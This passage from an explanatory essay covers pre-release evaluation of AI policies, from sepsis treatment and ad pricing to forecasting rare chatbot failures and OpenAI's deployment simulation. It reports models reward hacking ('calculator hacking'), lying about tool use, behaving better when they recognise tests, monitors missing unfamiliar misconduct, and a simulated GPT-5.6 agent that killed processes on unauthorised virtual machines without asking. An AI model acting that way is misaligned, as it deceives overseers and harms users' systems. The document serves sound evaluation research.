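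Records with many decisions are also harder to match in full. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time, and a typical record in the Boston data has 14 steps. If agreement were independent between steps, fewer than one patient in a million would match at all 14. Real agreement is more clustered, since a stable patient who needs little treatment may match at every step.

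To avoid weights of zero, the team evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. If the softened policy spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining 24 dose combinations, a single dose that differs from the recommendation still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the effective sample size for one sepsis policy, evaluated on 3,855 patients, was "only a few dozen". Three of them had also helped develop the AI Clinician. They conclude that learning from such records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because more records match a policy that is close to what doctors already do.

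### Patients who drop out of the estimate

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made the strongest criticism in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in most of the 500 versions in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors. Sepsis patients are very unlikely to do better without treatment, so the researchers suspected that the evaluation was flawed.

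For example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients are stable, receive no drugs, and survive 95% of the time. The other 400 are very ill, always receive drugs, and survive 60% of the time. The doctors' overall survival rate is 81%. Under a no-drug policy, the 400 treated patients have a weight of zero, so weighted importance sampling averages over only the stable 600 and gives 95%. Ordinary importance sampling divides by all 1,000 and gives 57%, as if all 400 would have died. The records are compatible with any survival rate from 57% to 97% under this policy, because nobody saw what would have happened to the 400 without treatment.

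Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, gave much the same explanation of the no-drug score and argued that it doesn't undermine the AI policy's score. If the method simply favoured healthy, untreated patients, they said, the AI policy would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended dose more than 5% of the time.

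The reply answers the simplest version of the criticism, but patients can also drop out of the evaluation because the AI policy and the doctor chose different active treatments. The AI policy's average dose doesn't show how often that happened among the sickest patients. The 5% figure is also a low threshold. With 25 combinations, a doctor choosing at random would pick any given one 4% of the time, and in the other 237 states the recommended dose was no more common than 5%. It would be more informative to report the effective sample size and how sick the most heavily weighted patients were.

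Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system. In one patient's record, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence against the original system, because a single patient may be an outlier and the two versions were built differently. Theirs used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments.

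### Causes missing from the records

Even with plenty of matching records, the estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on information missing from the data. In an invented example, 500 patients are severely ill and 500 mildly ill, but the records don't show which are which. Doctors can see the difference and give a higher dose to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Whatever the dose, 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones die.

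| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dose | 400 | 100 | 170 | 34% |
| Lower dose | 100 | 400 | 80 | 16% |

Importance weighting gives an estimated mortality rate of 16% for a policy of always giving the lower dose, but the true rate would be 25%. The effective sample size is 500, which is large enough to make the wrong estimate look reliable.

Gottesman and colleagues warn of this problem with early fluids, which doctors tend to give to sicker patients. The same problem also weakens the finding that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's. A doctor who saw signs of trouble that weren't in the data might have given an unusual dose to a patient who was already more likely to die.

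Summarising the data can hide the reason for a treatment, even when the hospital recorded it. Jeter and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary for that period could show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the system might then learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

### What later sepsis studies found

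Developers can restrict a policy to treatments that appear in the records. For example, the policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) cannot recommend vasopressors in any state where doctors never used them. This prevents some recommendations that have no evidence behind them, but it also forces some of the policy's agreement with doctors on vasopressors. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned good treatment.

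In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) wrote that learned sepsis policies still faced a "severe evaluation challenge". They proposed a new off-policy evaluation method and a reward that combines the main causes of mortality with indicators from treatment guidelines.

Other researchers tested how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied the AI Clinician's influence on prescribing in 24 patient scenarios, including some where its doses differed from those doctors had given. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared how often critical care physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following an AI system's advice. It also used records from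 a separate group of patients to estimate how well the recommended treatments would have worked compared with those clinicians gave, overall and by case complexity.

The 2026 study judged decisions by experts' ratings, not by whether patients survived. Ratings are an imperfect measure because the effect of a treatment on an individual sepsis patient is "largely unknowable", according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). Scenario studies can show whether advice would improve doctors' choices by current standards, but testing whether an unfamiliar dose saves lives requires a trial with patients. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, when they described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

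### From advertising logs to a launch decision

Advertising platforms have far more data than hospitals, and each auction involves only one pricing decision. Advertisers bid for space on a web page, and the platform sets a floor, the lowest payment it will accept. A higher floor can bring in more money per sale but leave more spaces unsold. In *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) compared 18 rules for raising floors, using seven days of auction logs with 53.3 million opportunities to show an advertisement and 12.2 million advertisements shown.

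They first replayed the auctions with the recorded bids. If a bid was at least as high as the new floor, the sale stood and the advertiser paid the old price or the new floor, whichever was higher. Otherwise the platform lost the sale. They considered only rules that keep or raise floors, because the logs don't show what an unsold space would have earned at a lower floor.

A rule then had to pass seven screens. It had to raise yield (revenue per opportunity) every day and by at least 0.5% overall. It had to keep at least 98% of filled impressions, both overall and on the worst day. It also had to keep at least 97% of clicks, 90% of conversions such as purchases, and 97% of a combined score that counts one conversion as ten clicks. Shekhar and Howard ranked the surviving rules by a lower bound on their gain, which is a form of pessimism.

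Sixteen of the 18 rules passed every screen. The other two had the smallest gains and failed only the 0.5% minimum. The table shows four of the 18 rules.

| Rule | Yield gain, main period | Yield gain, later period | Impressions kept, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise low floors to the 75th percentile if the bid is at least 100 units above the floor | 47.7% | 43.9% | 100.00% |
| Raise low positive floors to the 75th percentile | 35.5% | 30.0% | 100.00% |
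| Raise every floor by 30% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 99.40% |
| Raise low positive floors to the 25th percentile (failed) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.00% |

The screens removed so little partly because a replay keeps bids fixed. A limit on lost impressions can detect sales that fail because the recorded bid was too low, but not advertisers who respond to higher prices by bidding less or leaving. The top rule seems especially vulnerable to changes in bidding, because it raises the floor only when a bid exceeds it by 100 units or more. An advertiser who worked this out could bid just under 100 units above the floor and avoid the increase. The conversion screen also relied on only 391 conversions in the whole week.

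The top rule's lower bound is 45.8%, close to its estimated gain. The logs don't contain the probabilities with which the platform assigned floors, so Shekhar and Howard simulated a logging policy with known probabilities. The bound accounts for sampling noise under that simulation but not for any response by advertisers. They calculate that such a response would have to reduce the new yield by 32.3% to cancel the gain, but they have no data on how large it would be. The gain also appeared in the later period, for which they fixed all the rules in advance, so it wasn't peculiar to one week. That test was another replay, so it doesn't show how advertisers would respond either.

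They therefore recommended testing the top rule rather than launching it. For one to two weeks, the platform would record what the new rule would have done without applying it. For another two to four weeks, it would switch the rule on and off by hour on each advertising exchange. An ordinary A/B test could give misleading results because advertisers often use one budget for many auctions. If the new rule makes some auctions more expensive, an advertiser may have less to spend in the comparison group. The platform would review the guardrails daily and expand the rule gradually only if all of them held.

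Shekhar and Howard also compared their procedure with five simpler ones, such as choosing the rule with the highest replayed yield. All five picked the same rule and would have launched it immediately. This shows that Shekhar and Howard's procedure changes the decision, but not that it prevents a loss. They defined the simpler procedures as launching whichever rule ranked first, and no live result shows whether launching this one would have caused a loss.

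### Checking coverage, then certifying the policy

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes two checks before deployment. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

Before trying to improve the policy, the developer estimates how well the logged data cover the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. If coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting a range for the policy's value and withholding deployment until more data are available. If coverage is good enough, the developer trains the policy and computes a certificate, which is an upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one. The developer deploys the policy only once this limit is below a tolerance chosen in advance.

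The coverage gate does not always require matching whole histories. In the ten-step example, only one record in 1,024 matches at every step, but if many histories lead to the same state, the records may still cover each state and action well. A developer could then combine evidence from different patients. This works only if the state captures everything relevant about the history, and the AI Clinician's critics doubted that its four-hour summaries did.

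Certificates are harder to use outside small problems. For a learner that can run its own trials, the number of episodes needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. A problem the size of the AI Clinician's, with 750 states, 25 actions and 18 steps, gives about 109 million episodes if each step earns up to one point and the permitted loss is one point out of 18. The formula omits constants and logarithmic terms, and real problems can be much easier than the worst case. But even a problem a hundred times easier would need more than 60 times as many patients as the Boston data contained. Learning from fixed records adds a further factor for imperfect coverage.

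A chatbot has too many possible conversations to list as states, so any guarantee requires assuming a simpler structure. One common assumption is that rewards and changes of state are linear in a known set of features. Steier warns that applying guarantees based on this assumption to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence. He suggests a test for the linear assumption, but it uses data from a policy that acts at random, which neither a hospital nor a chatbot company could easily collect. He acknowledges that some of the other assumptions can rarely be checked in practice.

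The coverage check is useful even without a certificate. A developer can compute the effective sample size, list the cases where the old policy almost never took the action the new policy would take, and refuse to rely on estimates for those cases. Where mistakes do little harm, the developer can collect the missing data by choosing a small share of actions at random. If the advertising platform had chosen at random among all 18 rules and the existing floors in 1% of its auctions, a week's logs would have contained about 28,000 auctions for each option, and the probability of each choice would have been known. Intensive-care doctors can't randomise doses outside an approved trial.

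## Predicting rare failures before release

Unlike an intensive-care unit, a chatbot developer can run a new policy on as many prompts as its budget allows and check the replies before release. But even a very large test covers far fewer prompts than a popular service receives, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen to users every day.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations. The chance that $n$ independent tests contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A test without a single failure therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

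$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.003%, or 300 failures a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

By the same arithmetic, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

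Like the safety test in HC-RLHF, the rule depends on realistic test conversations and a judge that misses no failures. False alarms are also a problem, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds ten apparent failures per 100,000 replies, which may be more than the true rate of a serious failure.

Many safety tests also sample only one or a few replies per prompt, which can miss rare harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74.0% produced at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B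 with few replies per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge, which was another model. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 replies to each, even if every reply were harmless. Still, a request that draws a harmful reply once in 5,000 attempts will look safe in almost any ordinary test, and a large service may receive that request 5,000 times.

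### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a forecasting method based on this variation between prompts. It defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows a particular bad behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly draw a harmless reply in a test, but the probability shows how close the model is to failing. The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the developer adds prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way.

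1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

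The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the relationship in step 3 is approximately linear.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\log p$ by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase.

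| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measured values. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of 1 in 400,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 550. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fitting only ten points makes the forecasts sensitive to the particular test set.

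A service can also be risky when each prompt has only a small chance of causing a failure. If each of $n$ prompts receives one reply, and the reply to prompt $i$ fails independently with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. For a million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this is about 63%.

To test the method, the team had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, the bad behaviour was one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because the team could calculate its probability from the target model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close,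 across test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

Some forecasts were far off. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors involve tiny probabilities, where even being off by a large factor has little practical effect.

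Testing for a fixed sentence can also miss replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. A service that handles a billion prompts would need a much longer extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that deployment prompts are of the same kind as test prompts. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generator, but real attackers adapt to the model.

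Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate these probabilities. They shift the model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply, sample from this unsafe version, and use importance weighting to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outsider cannot apply it to a commercial chatbot.

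The same team found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request therefore learns little about how the model will respond to other wordings.

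Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This is a fairly easy test of forecasting because nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups, and the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first.

### Replaying real conversations with the new model

A developer can reuse prompts that people have already sent instead of inventing new ones. OpenAI published a method of this kind, called *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps.

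1. Sampling. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after automatic removal of identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. Replay. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. An automated pipeline searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. The team freezes a grading prompt for every category, old or new. A grader model counts the cases, and the resulting rate is the forecast.
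5. Check. After release, the team runs the same graders on real replies and compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

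OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with a set of real prompts that had already made earlier models misbehave, which the company uses for its system cards and launch decisions. The set covers only nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

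Results on difficult prompts can be misleading because these prompts come from a small and unusual part of the traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts, but in real use it fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, a fall the simulation had forecast.

The figure of 12 out of 13 somewhat overstates how useful the simulation would be, since a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16. Among the large changes, three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of the prompts on extremism. A fairer test may be the cases where the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5, since these are the warnings a developer would see.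 By the rates in the pater, there were 12 such cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 10.

### Forecast rates and observed rates

A release criterion usually limits a failure rate, so the developer needs to predict the rate itself as well as whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI reports that its predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

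| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well on lying about tools, where the rate tripled. But across all 20 categories, it was not significantly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had (p = 0.66). Its prediction was closer to the real rate in 11 categories and further off in 9. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less, because there the old rate was already nearly right and the simulation has errors of its own.

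Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible guess will correlate well, though, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the paper give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

The overall comparison depends on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have come out ahead on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and further behind if lying about tools, where it did well, were excluded.

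In its announcement, OpenAI described the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team recorded them publicly in advance. According to the paper's appendix, the team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later found and corrected two errors in the figures for comparison. For each stage, the table gives the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. The comparison with difficult prompts covers nine categories.

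| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row is strictly a prediction made before release, and neither of its results is statistically significant. The revised forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts, but the final correction made those prompts harder to beat, and Williams and colleagues say that the last result should not count as confirmation.

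### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this behavior, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, as a form of reward hacking. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. It rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

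Chance doesn't explain an error this large. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it reflected about three cases, and the 95% upper bound would be about 4 per 100,000. A developer with a limit of 20 per 100,000 would have approved the model by a wide margin, then seen it exceed the limit in use. A confidence bound on the simulated replies accounts only for sampling error.

To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rates must have come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, appeared to come from the simulation. The team suspects the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the live service, and says it has since addressed this. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been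 about 2.5 times. This estimate is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can confirm it.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence for the audit step. When the team ran the automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before release. However, this was a retrospective test on one fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the team concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The 3/n rule gives the same bound for 100,000 clean tests. The team needed 700,000 conversations because it assumed that a new behaviour must appear ten times before the audit is sure to detect it, and allowed for as many as ten such behaviours.

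### Tests that models recognise

Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than written tests are. A model that detects a test may behave better than it does in use. Suppose that in use a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, but only one in 100,000 when it detects a test. If the release criterion allows at most one in 10,000, the model will pass a test it recognises but exceed the limit after release. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the lower rate.

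Williams and colleagues measured how easily different tests can be recognised as tests. They collected GPT-5.2's conversations and task records from real use, the simulation and six groups of traditional evaluations, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about who is checking the work and how.

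| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The other four groups, which test coding and question answering, had detection rates between 98.9% and 100%. Many of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

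A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In the scheming and reward-hacking tests, however, monitors that read the model's reasoning judged that thoughts about the test influenced its decisions far more often than in simulated conversations. Simulated conversations therefore give developers a better way to predict how a model will behave when nobody seems to be checking.

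The comparison is less favourable to simulation than it looks because it left out the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in launch decisions. These come from real conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that many of its evaluations of this type do not share the problem. The results also cover only GPT-5.2, and a more capable model might notice flaws in a simulation that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Simulating agents

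Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, edit them or contact other systems. If the developer lets an unreleased model act on live systems, the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses.

The research team worked from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds,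 so another judge might still find differences.

OpenAI had already used the method for a release decision in April. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed recent conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards acted. OpenAI describes the pipeline as "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. Publishing a number is useful anyway because anyone with the real rate can later check the estimate, though the card doesn't include that check.

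OpenAI also replayed internal coding work with GPT-5.5 and had a monitor rate misconduct from 0 to 4. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misconduct was minor. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and no case reached level 4.

Tests suggest that the monitor may underrate unfamiliar failures. It caught 97.6% of known level 3 cases. To imitate misconduct that nobody had foreseen, OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases that severely. It still gave 95% of them at least level 2, but human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4. OpenAI is developing further checks to send unusual lower-level cases to people.

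A simulation of internal traffic with GPT-5.6 revealed more serious examples. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi read the model's system card as evidence that it was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying.

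### Whether outsiders can check

OpenAI employees designed the simulation, ran it and judged its success, using conversations that the company cannot share. The paper reports its failures openly, which counts in its favour, but no outsider has repeated its comparison of predicted rates with real ones.

Outsiders could run a version of the method on public data. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations that users of a free chatbot service agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll, who also work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of them with five of the company's models. The resulting rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, despite the age of the conversations. For the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Their WildChat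 predictions of which of two models would misbehave more often were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Public chats were much less useful for predicting behavior that involves tools and long tasks. In six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll found forecast errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges and contains few situations where an agent could claim to have run a search or finished a job. Outside auditors also don't have the real rates, so they depend on the company to show whether the forecasts were right.

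### Failures missing from the old conversations

OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A test of that size would usually distinguish between policies A and B in the first example, because 200,000 conversations with A would contain about 20 severe failures and the same number with B would usually contain none. But at ten million messages a day, a failure slightly too rare for the simulation to measure could still happen almost 50 times daily.

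Sampling will usually miss rarer failures. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. If every such failure came from an identifiable 1% of conversations, a million samples from that 1% would contain about ten. The benefit depends on identifying the risky conversations correctly, because the extra samples would miss a failure that occurred elsewhere.

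A larger sample doesn't help with situations that the old conversations never contained. When a model gains a new tool, people use it for tasks that no earlier user could have requested. The GPT-5.4 study also excluded business accounts, access through OpenAI's programming interface, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so its forecasts apply to only part of the company's traffic. The mix of requests shifts even within that part. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may account for some of this. Replaying the most recent conversations should reduce the error, but attackers who study a new model after its release will still send it prompts that no earlier sample contains. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests alongside the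 simulation.

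## Experiments with users on whether what they choose serves them

Simulated conversations can show what a new model writes, but not how people react to it. To measure reactions, developers usually run an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. If $y$ is a recorded measure for each user, such as whether they approve of the replies, the test estimates

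$$\hat\Delta = \bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar y_{\text{old}}$$

the difference between the two groups' averages. Chance alone decides who gets which version, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference too large for sampling noise must come from the new version. The developer needs neither importance weights nor a model that predicts outcomes.

An A/B test therefore measures the average effect on whatever the developer records, for the people in the test, while it lasts. A harm that builds up over months will hardly show in a two-week test. The average can rise even if a few users are seriously harmed. Bad advice to a user about her marriage can also hurt her husband, who may be in neither group. Some benefits don't show up in clicks, or even count against the new version, because users send fewer messages when the first answer solves their problem than when they have to keep asking.

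### A gain for most users and harm to one in 5,000

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises its approval among users from 80% to 81% but seriously harms one user in 5,000, perhaps by encouraging them to stop taking a medicine. The developer gives it to 20,000 users and compares them with 20,000 who keep the old version. The difference in approval has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test has about a 71% chance of finding a statistically significant gain.

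About four of the 20,000 users will come to harm. Even if all four disapprove of the chatbot, they lower the approval rate by only 0.02 points, a fiftieth of the gain. A developer who looks only at approval will probably release the new version.

Recording the harm may not be enough to change the decision. If the harm never happens under the old version, four cases under the new one could still be chance (p = 0.125). The developer would need six cases to reach the usual 5% threshold, and would see six or more only about one time in five. If one user in 1,000 suffers the same harm for other reasons under either version, the developer should expect 24 cases under the new version and 20 under the old, and would need about 430,000 users in each group to detect the difference reliably.

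A large company has that many users. With 500 million, the new version would win five million extra approvals and harm 100,000 people. Someone could decide whether 50 extra approvals are worth one such harm, but only if the company had thought to record the harm. A guardrail metric also covers only the harms a company has thought to record. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was favourable.

### How users learn to ignore advertisements

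Showing more advertisements can raise revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group measured this slow effect.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because the immediate effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, often by more than the slow effect the team wanted to measure. The team therefore added a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same version after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in how often users click must come from what those users have learned.

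A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happened, the team ran a second experiment that gave the new version to a different random set of users each day. These users saw the same version as the long-term group that day, but still had their old habits because they had spent nearly all their time with the old version. The difference between the two groups showed how far the long-term users had changed.

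Willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. As an invented example, suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% at once, while users gradually become 8% less likely to click and cover half the remaining distance every 60 days. Revenue after $t$ days, relative to the old version, is

$$1.05\left[1 - 0.08\left(1 - 2^{-t/60}\right)\right]$$

On day 14, revenue is still 3.7% higher. The gain disappears after about 78 days, and in the long run revenue is 3.4% lower, so a two-week test would show an increase when the long-run effect is a decrease.

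In 2011, Google used these studies to change how it ranked advertisements, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business. Each study usually took about three months, so the team had very few data points for predicting the effect of future changes.

The method works only if users notice poor quality and act on it. People can tell when an advertisement has wasted their time, so their later clicks contain information that clicks from the first two weeks lack. But someone who receives flattering but bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

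### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

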